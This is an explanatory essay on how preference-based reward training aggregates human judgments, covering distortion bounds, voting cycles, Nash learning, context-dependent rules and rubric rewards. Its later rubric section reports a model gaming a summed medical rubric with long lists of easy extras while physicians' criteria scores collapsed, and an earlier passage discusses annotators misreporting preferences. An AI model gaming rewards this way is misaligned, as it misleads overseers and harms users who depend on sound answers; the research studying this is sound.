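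This condition seems reasonable when annotators mostly agree and make similar-sized errors on every response, as when they judge two summaries of the same article. It fails when one response matters a great deal to a few people. In the grant example, the benefit of including the information ranges from 0 to 1, while the benefit of leaving it out ranges only from 0 to 0.1, so the deviations have very different distributions. The deviations are also not independent, because the people who gain from one response are exactly those who don't gain from the other.

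The theorem would not apply if annotators gave ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to people's actual benefits by least squares, the standard way of fitting a curve to numbers, converges to the average benefit. But this requires benefits measured on a common scale, and annotators' ratings don't share one. The grant calculation has the same weakness, because adding up benefits assumes that 0.1 represents the same benefit for a rich student as for a poor one.

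### How much benefit can be lost?

An impossibility theorem doesn't say whether the loss is large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it with a ratio from voting theory:

distortion = highest average benefit any policy could achieve / average benefit of the trained policy

All benefits lie between 0 and 1, and a method's distortion is the ratio for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means people get half of what they could have had. If training makes the chatbot always omit the grant, the ratio in that example is 0.20 / 0.08 = 2.5.

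Their analysis assumes that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing y over z with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))), where u is that person's benefit. The parameter η measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) When η is near 0, choices are almost random. When it is very large, people nearly always pick the better response, however small the difference. Applied to the college chatbot, the model gives these votes:

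| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Vote for omitting the grant if the minority needs it badly | Vote for omitting it if the minority hardly needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 47% | 52% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 49% | 58% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 58% | 66% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% | 80% |

In the first two rows, the majority is right. Richer students hardly care, so nearly half of them choose at random against their slight preference, while the poorer students vote almost as a bloc at the higher value of η. As η grows, the richer students follow their small preference more consistently and outvote the poorer students because there are more of them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe the same limit: the more reliably comparisons follow people's true order, the less they show about how strongly people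 feel. So the careful, consistent annotators whom developers try to hire can make this problem worse. A developer who sees 58% for omitting the grant also can't tell which situation produced it, since that figure appears on both sides of the table.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) · (1 + e⁻ʰ) / (1 − e⁻ʰ), with h = η

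which is close to η/2 when η is large. They suggest 4.6 as a plausible value of η, on the assumption that a person picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. The limit is then about 2.34.

To see where it comes from, imagine many responses, one of which is special. A small minority gets 1 from the special response and 0 from the rest. Everyone else gets 0 from it and 0.01 from each of the others. With η at 4.6, every comparison between two responses is an exact tie when the minority is about 2.3% of people. The votes then look like coin flips, so no method can do better than guess which response is special. Yet the special response has an average benefit of about 0.023, which is 2.35 times the 0.0098 for each of the others. The ratio arises because the logistic curve flattens. A member of the minority cares 100 times as much as anyone else, but moves the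 vote only about 43 times as far.

Standard reward training can do worse than this limit. When training doesn't restrict how far the policy moves from its starting point, the distortion is at least about η for large η, and never more than the square of the limit, which is about 5.5 when η is 4.6. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains on the pairwise preferences without first turning them into a reward, reaches the limit exactly.

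Standard training can do much worse when the policy has to stay close to its starting point, because distortion can then grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, X, Y and Z. Most people like Z best and get a little value from X, while a tiny minority likes only Y. Nearly all of the comparisons pit X or Y against Z. Both usually lose, but the minority's votes give Y a slightly better record against Z, so Y gets a higher reward than X. This would do no harm if the policy could produce Z, but its starting version almost never does, and the KL limit keeps it that way. Training therefore favors Y over X, even though hardly anyone wants Y. If the developer draws the two responses in a pair in a correlated way instead of independently, the distortion has no upper bound.

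A newer analysis by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, greatly weakens this part of the case against RLHF. It shows that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting policy tends to give. In the example, people mostly judged Z, which the policy never produced. Without a mismatch, RLHF that also caps the size of its rewards has a distortion proportional to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. According to the paper's plain-language summary, the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers who sample comparisons from a recent version of their own policy probably have little mismatch. Those who use a reward model trained on another company's responses have less reason to be confident of that.

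These are all worst-case bounds, and the populations that produce them may be rare. In the population behind the 2.34 bound, almost nobody gets much from any response, so the large ratio is between two tiny benefits. The bound therefore doesn't mean that users of a typical chatbot get less than half of the benefit they could have had. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, under methods like Nash learning, distortion within a group approaches 1, meaning almost no loss, when nearly all its members share a favorite response that the policy is free to give.

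They also tested this on real people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and checking the results against ratings they had held back. Nash learning, which gave everyone the same mix of coffees, had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group did worst, meaning that group still got about 78% of the benefit available to it. A version that could serve different groups differently lowered the distortion to 1.08. The disagreement over coffee was mild, and no one in the study stood to lose what a student loses by missing a grant, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where a minority has far more at stake.

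Distortion also treats average benefit as the goal, which some people would reject. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer the first. Data with only one comparison per person can't be used to act on that preference either, because it doesn't show whether everyone is indifferent or the population is evenly split. Asking each person more than one question can help.

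### Why annotators may gain by misreporting

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, and the ibuprofen example shows how. B beats A overall only because it does so well against C. Suppose 11 of the 60 people who like A best pretend to prefer C to B. B's share against C falls from 90% to 79%, and its average falls to 59.5%, just under A's 60%. A now has the highest reward because its supporters lied about a comparison that doesn't include A. The 40 people who dislike A can't lower its reward, since they already rank it last, but the ten who like C best could restore B's lead by pretending to prefer B to C.

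Switching to another rule doesn't remove the problem. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) cite theorems from the 1970s showing that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. They add that a vote may be harder to manipulate if people don't know how others will vote or how the developer will count the votes, but that developers often can't guarantee that people won't know these things.

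*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends these results to AI training methods that estimate a separate reward function for each annotator and then combine them. Under one such method, a single dishonest annotator can make the final policy almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody, including that annotator, cares about. But with k annotators, any method that always makes honesty the best strategy can do k times worse than the best policy, because it must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. Using cautious estimates and taking the median of the annotators' estimated preferences approximately avoids this problem, but only under extra assumptions about the data and the available policies.

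These proofs show what annotators could gain, but they don't measure how often anyone tries. A contractor who labels hundreds of unrelated pairs has little to gain. People have more to gain when they will live with the result, as with the college chatbot or any system that learns from its users' ratings on politics or religion.

The best argument for ignoring intensity is also that people can lie about it. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate a response from 0 to 10. Two think it deserves a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so the honest average is 5. If the third person reports 0 instead, the average drops to 4, closer to what that person wanted. The median is 6 either way. Pairwise comparisons offer similar protection, because an annotator can choose A but can't exaggerate how much they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise accept that giving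 less weight to extreme preferences can be good, and warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

In the grant example, a developer might ask students how much the information matters to them and weight their votes accordingly. This would solve the problem if everyone answered honestly. But richer students could also claim that the answer they prefer is worth 1 to them, and if everyone did so, the weighted vote would be 80 to 20 again. Weighting votes by intensity helps the minority only if the developer can check the students' claims or the majority doesn't exaggerate. Ignoring intensity prevents only this kind of dishonesty. The 11 annotators who made response B lose did so by reversing one comparison, without overstating how much they cared.

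## Can any single reward fit a group's preferences?

In the ibuprofen vote with three candidates, a reward that ranked A first, B second and C third would have agreed with the majority on every pair. The standard fit put B first instead, because it follows the Borda count. But for some sets of votes, no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair.

### Three consistent people and a circular majority

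Three annotators now rank the same responses: A's qualified reassurance, B's advice against the combination and C's refusal to discuss medicines. The first wants a direct answer and ranks them A, B, C. The second is cautious and ranks them B, C, A. The third would prefer chatbots to stay out of medicine but thinks any that do answer should be informative, and ranks them C, A, B.

Each of these people has consistent preferences. But the first and third prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A, so each preference has a two-thirds majority. This circular group preference is called a Condorcet cycle.

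To match a two-thirds majority exactly, a reward gap has to equal the log-odds, ln 2 or about 0.69. Around the whole circle the gaps would have to satisfy

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08

But the left side is always zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once, so no three numbers can fit these votes.

The best available reward is flat, meaning that it scores all three responses equally. Every response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have a Borda count of 50%, and equal Borda counts give equal rewards. A flat reward predicts an even split on every pair, even though each pair has a two-thirds majority. Three annotators who picked at random would produce the same reward, so by the test for loss, the information about the cycle is lost. Training on a flat reward also leaves the policy unchanged.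 If the starting policy gave A 80% of the time, the trained policy does too, whatever the value of β.

Even votes that form no cycle can be impossible for a single reward to fit exactly. In the earlier vote, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A were 0.41, 2.20 and −0.41. They add up to 2.20 rather than 0, so no reward reproduces those percentages, although the order A, B, C satisfies every majority. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, some reward meets the weaker goal of agreeing with every majority if and only if there is no cycle.

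### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues also prove that if at least three annotators draw their rankings at random, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the simplest version of their model, all rankings are equally likely. Three annotators can then rank three responses in 216 ways, 12 of which (5.6%) form a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so they would have between six and seven such cycles on average.

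The theorem describes a model whose simplest version assumes that people's preferences have nothing in common, whereas real annotators mostly agree that a correct, readable answer is better than a garbled one. The theorem also counts a single cycle anywhere among the responses, even one among three bad answers that the policy would hardly ever give.

Cycles seem to be much less common in real votes. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers rankings from many sources, including Formula 1 seasons and the Tour de France. In 86% of these "elections", one option beat every other head to head, and in another 8%, at least one option never lost. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to at least one other, which guarantees a cycle. Rankings of cities had an outright winner least often, only 37% of the time. *Paradoxical Oddities in Two Multiwinner Elections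 from Scotland* (2023) examines votes for several seats at once. Only 18 of the 1,079 elections in its database lacked a full set of winners whom majorities preferred to every candidate outside the set.

Elections are an imperfect guide, however. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that an election has a fixed list of candidates, and that theorists often assume each voter ranks them all. Annotators, by contrast, see a few samples from an unlimited range of responses, and more options mean more chances for a cycle.

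Closer evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million of its votes to compare the usual method, which gives each model one score, with more flexible methods, including one that allows cycles. On votes held back from the fit, the flexible methods reduced the average loss by at most about 0.02%, and on pairs of models that were not in the fitting data they did worse than plain scores. If cycles between models were common and strong, allowing for them should have helped more.

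*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) examines every chain in the Arena data in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. A Bradley–Terry ranking kept the three in that order in only 77% of cases. The other 23% aren't necessarily cycles. The earlier ibuprofen vote contains no cycle, but it would count as a failure here because the fit put B above A. Where two models have met only a few times, the majority may also be due to chance.

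Another limitation of Arena votes is that they pool many prompts. Pooling might cancel out cycles on single prompts. It can also create cyclic patterns, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) warns about its own search for them in 15,001 Arena votes. A reward model scores responses to one prompt, and standard preference data can't show how often those responses form cycles. Detecting a cycle takes at least three responses to the same prompt, with several people judging each pair, and developers usually collect two responses.

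Researchers who build models for cyclic preferences have therefore made their own test cases. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) started from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. The researchers switched the criterion from one comparison to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty and B might beat C on helpfulness. This produced four sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples. A developer who merges helpfulness and harmlessness labels without recording which criterion each label used could create such cycles by accident.

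On this evidence, cycles probably matter less than losing information about how strongly people hold their preferences. The vote on the Pell Grant went wrong with only two possible answers, and a cycle needs at least three.

### What a richer representation can and can't fix

So far, each response's score could be chosen independently of the others. A real reward model first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the reward from that list. If two responses have the same representation, they get the same reward.

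*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong, Yu and Poupart, works out what this does to the fit. Its yardstick is the excess loss, meaning how much worse the reward model predicts votes than a perfect predictor that knew every vote share. The excess splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ q)

Here p is the true vote share for a pair of responses, q is the share the reward model predicts, and p̃ is the average true share over all pairs the model does not distinguish. The first part is the loss from merging responses that people treat differently. The second is the loss from forcing the remaining differences into one set of scores.

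The three-person cycle shows how the parts trade off. Suppose the representation records only whether a response discusses medicines, so A and B look identical. C beats A two to one and loses to B two to one, which averages to an even split. A flat reward matches that split perfectly, so the second part is zero and the first is 0.057 for each comparison between different responses. A richer representation that separates all three responses reduces the first part to zero but exposes the cycle, which raises the second part to 0.057 and leaves the total unchanged.

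The first part never increases if each richer representation keeps all the distinctions of the one before. The second part can increase, and the paper proves a lower limit on it that depends on how often the visible vote shares form cycles and how large the majorities in those cycles are.

Dong and colleagues tested this on joke ratings from the Jester dataset, sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. They used a ready-made language model to represent each item and gave one score to all items that shared a representation. As the representation became more detailed, the loss from merging items fell and the loss from forcing one set of scores on everyone rose in all three datasets. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

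A model with a richer representation can always give the same scores as before, so its lowest possible total can't be higher. Where the measured total rose, something other than the cycles must have contributed, such as an imperfect fit. The second part also doesn't measure cycles alone, because the earlier ibuprofen vote, which has none, would add to it. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that giving a reward model a richer representation won't remove the misfit that comes from combining the preferences of people who disagree.

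### Reversing a unanimous preference

A reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when everyone agrees which is better, because real models use the same parameters to score every response. This couldn't happen if each response had its own score and annotators were consistent, since a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda count.

A very crude reward might be a single weight multiplied by the length of the response. Suppose everyone prefers a 200-word answer to a 20-word one, and prefers the 20-word answer to a 40-word version padded with an irrelevant sentence. The 200-word answer is much longer than the two answers it beats, so those comparisons raise the weight much more than the padded pair lowers it. The fitted weight is therefore positive, and the padded version scores higher than the original, even though everyone prefers the original.

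That reward is too simple to express what people want. However, Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that the problem can remain even when the reward isn't too simple. In that setting, each annotator's own reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, so at least one such sum correctly ranks a pair on which all annotators agree. The fitted weights can still reverse that ranking, under the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of others. Fitting balances all the comparisons at once, and a pair whose features hardly differ has little influence on the result. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the finding to more complex rewards. These proofs show that a reversal is possible, but they don't estimate how often it happens in practice.

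### Adding a near-copy

Suppose the developer samples one more response to the ibuprofen prompt, A′, which is A in slightly different words. The three annotators have no preference between A and A′ and otherwise treat them alike.

| Response | Average share before | Average share after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| A′ | – | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 50% | 44% | 0 | −0.17 |
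| C | 50% | 56% | 0 | 0.17 |

C now comes first because it beats both copies of A, and B comes last because it loses to both. No annotator's opinion has changed, and two thirds still prefer B to C. With β at 0.1, training on these rewards would multiply the odds of C over B by almost 30.

Halpern and colleagues explain why this matters more for language models than for elections. A model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers, which it rephrases or reorders, so the number of near-copies depends largely on how the developer sampled. They also describe a repair by Procaccia and colleagues, which weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response, so responses in crowded areas count for less. If A and A′ together got the weight that A had alone, the rewards in the table would be flat again. The repair provably works if vote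 shares change smoothly from one response to a similar one, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity, and two answers that differ only in the word "not" may look very close.

The Bradley–Terry formula can also underestimate how one-sided votes between near-copies will be, because people comparing two similar answers look at the few details that differ. Bakshi and colleagues give the example of two sizes of Llama 3. The larger won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive contests between them, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Correcting for this effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but it is unclear whether the effect distorts reward models. In a dataset of human judgments on summaries, pairs written by the same policy did get more one-sided votes than the formula predicts, but this didn't hold up in the training portion alone.

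### Nash learning: keeping the comparisons

A developer can avoid fitting people's comparisons to one scale by not computing a reward. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a preference model that takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and its payoff is the chance that people prefer that response to the other policy's. The goal is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

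With a fixed set of responses and no KL penalty, the solution matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which chooses the winner at random with calculated probabilities. The ibuprofen cycle is small enough to solve by hand. Let the policy give A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. We only need to check rivals that always give the same response, because any other rival's result is an average of theirs.

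1. Against a rival that always gives A, the policy gains when it gives C and loses equally when it gives B. To avoid losing on average it needs c ≥ b.
2. Against a rival that always gives B, it gains with A and loses with C, so it needs a ≥ c.
3. Against a rival that always gives C, it gains with B and loses with A, so it needs b ≥ a.

Together these require a ≥ c ≥ b ≥ a, so all three probabilities are one third.

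A flat reward would lead to the same policy as the lottery if the starting policy gave the three responses equally often. When the votes aren't perfectly balanced, even a small reward gap can make a strongly optimised policy give one response nearly every time, while the lottery still mixes all three. With the duplicate in the table, the lottery still gives B and C one third each, and A and A′ share the remaining third. This protection covers only exact copies, and Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, however close it is to the original.

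A drawback of mixing is that a user who asks about ibuprofen gets reassurance, caution or a refusal by chance, and may get a different response by asking again.

It is also less common than the cycle suggests. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, Nash learning mixes responses only when no response beats every other by a majority. In the earlier vote, A beat every other response, so the method would always give A, which 40 of the 100 annotators ranked last. Liu and colleagues see the result as good news for minorities, because such winners are rare in their random-ranking model when there are many responses. But 86% of the real rankings had an outright winner. If preferences over chatbot responses are similar, Nash learning will usually settle on the majority's favourite, and its data don't show how much the minority minds. A stronger argument for Nash learning is that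 it has the best possible worst-case guarantee on average benefit, as Gölz and colleagues established.

The amount of compute the method needs depends on the preference model. A model that takes both responses as input must run once for every pair, so comparing 10 responses takes 45 runs and comparing 100 takes 4,950. A reward model runs once per response, so it needs only 10 and 100. The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also runs once per response, turning each into a short list of numbers, and then compares the lists with arithmetic that takes little compute.

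Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that lists of any fixed length fail for some cycles, because they can't also represent a response that beats everything in the cycle. Their model therefore adds an ordinary reward gap to the cyclic part. They train the policy against earlier versions of itself, starting with the reward and gradually adding the cyclic part. Using a small preference model built on Google's Gemma-2B, they reached a 44.75% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 46.8% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks where a language model judges the answers. Both results were clearly better than those of an existing self-play method with a Bradley–Terry reward.

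However, the comparison changed both the preference model and the training schedule, so cycles may not explain the gain. On RewardBench 2, which tests only the preference model, the improvement over a Bradley–Terry reward with the same Gemma model was 1.23%. Huang and colleagues highlight the results in the "Ties" category, which covers prompts with several equally good answers. Preferences on such prompts need not be cyclic, and a single reward can represent them by giving the good answers equal scores.

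## What happens to rules that hold only in some contexts?

Annotators can agree completely and still produce a misleading reward if the rule they agree on depends on something the dataset leaves out. Suppose the prompt is "What's the maximum single dose of this sedative?" One response gives the dose, and the other withholds it and suggests asking a pharmacist. Annotators see a note about who is asking, and they all follow the rule that a ward nurse should get the dose and an anonymous teenager should not. The developer saves the prompt, the responses and the choice, but not the note.

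If 60% of the labels come from nurse cases, the fitted reward favors giving the dose by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, for everyone who sends the prompt. As in the ibuprofen example, an evenly balanced starting policy and a β of 0.1 turn that gap into a 98% chance of giving the dose, even to teenagers. If only 30% of the labels came from nurse cases, the reward would favor withholding the dose by 0.85, and nurses would hardly ever get an answer. So the chatbot's behaviour depends on the mix of cases the contractor happened to supply, although nobody disagrees about the rule.

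Recording the role gives two clear and opposite results, because the nurse labels all favor giving the dose and the teenager labels all oppose it. Even if one label in 20 were mistaken, the gap would be about 2.9 in favor of the dose for nurses and about 2.9 against it for teenagers.

A reward model that reads the prompt can in principle represent any rule whose condition appears there, such as the user saying that they are a nurse. But the labels must also show that this condition is the one that matters. Suppose every nurse in the data writes in clinical shorthand and every teenager writes casually. The labels then fit "give the dose to nurses" and "give the dose to people who use clinical shorthand" equally well, and a teenager who copies a phrase from a medical website may get the dose. More labels of the same kind won't help, because the developer needs examples of nurses who write casually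 and teenagers who use clinical shorthand to distinguish the two rules.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) reduces the data needed by assuming that context changes how much a feature matters but not the underlying preference. In its example, a robot that used to ignore a stove must keep away once the stove is hot. Its owner has always put safety before speed, and the heat only makes distance from the stove more important. In tests with simulated users, learning the preference and the effect of context separately took a tenth as many comparisons. The dose rule might fit this pattern if the difference between the nurse and the teenager is the risk of misuse, but someone has to identify that feature first.

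None of this is needed when the target is the same in every context, as when tests grade a piece of code. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that a single score is valid for objectives that people can measure, compare and legitimately trade off, and that stay stable across contexts. They also include asking for clarification among the actions a system should choose from. If the chatbot doesn't know who wants the dose, asking may be the best response, but comparing only giving the dose with withholding it can't show that.

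### Choosing a context before judging

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the judgment into two steps. The system first decides which context applies, then decides which response is better in that context. This also splits the possible error. Let Δ(z) be how much better one response is than the other in context z, and p(z | x) the chance of that context given prompt x. Hats mark the model's estimates. If the goal is the average benefit across contexts, then

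error ≤ Σ p(z | x) · |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| · |p(z | x) − p̂(z | x)|

The first sum covers mistakes about what is right in each context. The second covers mistakes about which context applies.

For example, suppose stating the dose is better by 1 for a nurse and worse by 4 for a teenager, and 60% of the people who ask are nurses. On average, stating it is worse by 1.0 (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4). A model that has both values right but puts the share of nurses at 90% will estimate that stating it is better by 0.5. The error of 1.5 comes entirely from the second sum (1 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3). More labels on what nurses and teenagers should be told wouldn't reduce this error.

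Making the context more specific makes responses easier to judge but the context harder to choose. For example, if the context is "the preferred response is A", judging is trivial, but choosing the context is as hard as the original problem. The approach is useful when one piece of context determines the answer to many comparisons. Pitis and colleagues tested this with five invented user profiles. Their model matched the profile's preferences 53% of the time without a profile, 76% with one inferred from 32 earlier choices, and 80% with the true one.

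Choosing the wrong context can remove most of the benefit of supplying one. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tests models that estimate how far a robot has got through a task. Supplying the correct context for each subtask cut the average error of two models by 77% and 78%. When each subtask's starting point came from the model's own previous estimate, one model's error still fell by 70%, but the other's fell by only 7%.

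Pitis and colleagues tested whether language models use context at all by building a dataset of over 20,000 paired examples in which the better response depends entirely on the context. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and each is better under one of two criteria. A second version of the dataset replaces the criteria with scenarios, such as a student writing for a nutrition class. Without context, models can only guess which response is better. Eight existing models chose correctly 68% to 93% of the time when given the criterion, and 63% to 81% when given the scenario. A small model the researchers trained on such pairs reached 98% and 96%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, and the researchers designed them to be easy to judge once the context is known, so real cases would probably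 be harder.

They also added an instruction to ordinary preference data, asking for bad examples and telling the model to rate poor responses highly. On one dataset, the instruction had almost no effect on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which picked the normally better response 88% of the time without it and 87% with it. GPT-4 Turbo mostly followed the instruction, picking the normally better response 31% of the time. These models are old, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows that adding a condition to the input doesn't guarantee that a reward model will use it. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related check for reward models that read examples of a user's earlier choices. The check reverses those choices so that the right answer reverses too, then counts how often a previously correct model changes its verdict.

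### How context changes evaluators' verdicts

Evaluators also have to guess at important details that a prompt leaves out. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. Three language models all classified 1,881 of the queries as needing more context. One was "Is coffee good for you?", where the answer may depend on whether the user has high blood pressure. The researchers generated follow-up questions with plausible answers, and had people and language models compare responses with and without this added context.

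When evaluators saw the added context but the responses stayed the same, agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, which was too little to rule out chance. Agreement among language-model judges rose by 8 to 11 points, and their overall favorite changed in all three pairs of models tested. Human evaluators' favorite changed in two pairs, but only when the competing models had also received the context and so gave different responses. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges respond more strongly because they systematically check whether a response meets each stated constraint. This matters for training because AI judges now supply many of the rewards.

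When a model doesn't know the context, its default answer still suits some users better than others. An AI judge in the same study rated GPT-4o's default answers as most suitable for Western users, people with middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with the judge's, so the pattern is tentative.

### Written rules can keep the condition

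Someone who writes a rule can state when it applies, which a comparison leaves out. The rule may cover all of a model's behaviour, as in the constitution Anthropic uses, or a single prompt.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published rules as they stood in March, before a reorganisation in October. Hard rules applied whatever a user or developer asked for, while defaults applied until someone changed them. For example, a user who asked to be insulted for fun could generally get insults, despite a default against abuse. A further set of principles added safeguards for users under 18. A pooled comparison doesn't record any of these distinctions. The document describes intended behaviour and, by design, omits the details of training, so it doesn't show how reliably the reward reflects the conditions on each rule.

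Rubrics have a more direct route. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had strong language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt. The writer of a rubric for one prompt can take its circumstances into account in advance. The nurse's prompt can get "states the maximum dose", and the teenager's can get "does not state a dose". The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets:

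r = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. In this study an essential criterion had weight 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Gunjal and colleagues point out that rule-based graders, which check for an exact answer or run a test, are the special case with one criterion.

They tested models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. A model trained with rubrics scored 35.9%, and one trained on a plain grade from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. Some of that advantage came from reference answers, which the rubric writers had seen. A model trained with rubrics written without them scored 32.0%, about the same as one trained with a grader that compared each response with the reference answer (31.7%). In a separate test, a fixed list of generic criteria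 for every prompt, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

### What adding up the criteria discards

The formula above can lose the condition again. Suppose the user's role is unknown, and a rubric for the sedative prompt has four equally weighted criteria. The correct dose should count only if the chatbot has found out who is asking.

| Response | Finds out who is asking | Gives correct dose | Lists side effects | Warns about alcohol | Summed reward | Reward if the dose depends on asking |
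|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose at once | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Asks before giving a dose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The sum gives both responses 0.75, although one breaks the rule. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that different patterns of met and unmet criteria can get the same summed reward. Their remedy treats the whole pattern as evidence of the response's quality, but it assumes that meeting any criterion indicates higher quality. That assumption fails here because giving the dose without asking makes the response worse.

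The last column uses a method from Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They link criteria that depend on one another and reduce the credit for a criterion when its condition probably doesn't hold:

qᵢ = pᵢ · Π (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) · λ)

Here pᵢ is the grader's estimate that the response meets criterion i, qᵢ is the adjusted value, and the product runs over the criteria that i depends on. The number λ is the fraction of credit that remains when the condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a criterion that doesn't apply without its condition. Treating the question about the user's role as a strong prerequisite cuts the credit for the dose from 1 to 0.2, so the first response gets 2.2 points out of 4, or 0.55.

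Such links seem to be common. Lv and colleagues' automatic procedure found at least one in 92% of HealthBench rubrics. Two people checked 180 links from three benchmarks and judged about 92% of them valid. The researchers then trained two language models with different ways of combining the criteria, and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal tasks:

| Training reward | Average score |
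|---|---|
| Criteria added up | 66.5 |
| Conditions written into each criterion, then added up | 70.2 |
| Dependent credit reduced by the formula | 73.3 |

Better wording therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement, and the change in arithmetic for the rest. Cancelling all dependent credit whenever a condition failed scored about 64, worse than the plain sum. The researchers suggest that this strict version removes deserved credit when the grader makes a mistake. Most of the evidence comes from AI judges' scores, but in a blind test of 250 pairs, people preferred the responses from the model trained with the formula in 73% of the cases where they had a preference.

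*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that adding up criteria can make a model's answers much worse. It reports training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics whose criteria were simply summed. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

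The researchers could see the cause before any training by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore leave out a decision and recover the lost reward with a long list of easy extras.

They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed other parts of the training. Halving the maximum length left the score on the physicians' criteria at 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. Grouping the criteria, so that a group earned credit only if the response met every criterion in it, raised the score to 34.9. Having the grader read the whole list and give one overall grade raised it to 36.7. An overall grade can take conditions into account because the grader sees the criteria together,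 but nobody can tell how the grader weighed them. All these versions scored far below the untrained model. An AI judge applied the physicians' criteria, so the results don't show how clinicians would rate the answers.

Even the weights in a sum may not show how much each criterion affects the total. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that graders often give scores between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. If a grader gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for failing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, the first has four times the effect with equal weights, even though the grader is right about both.

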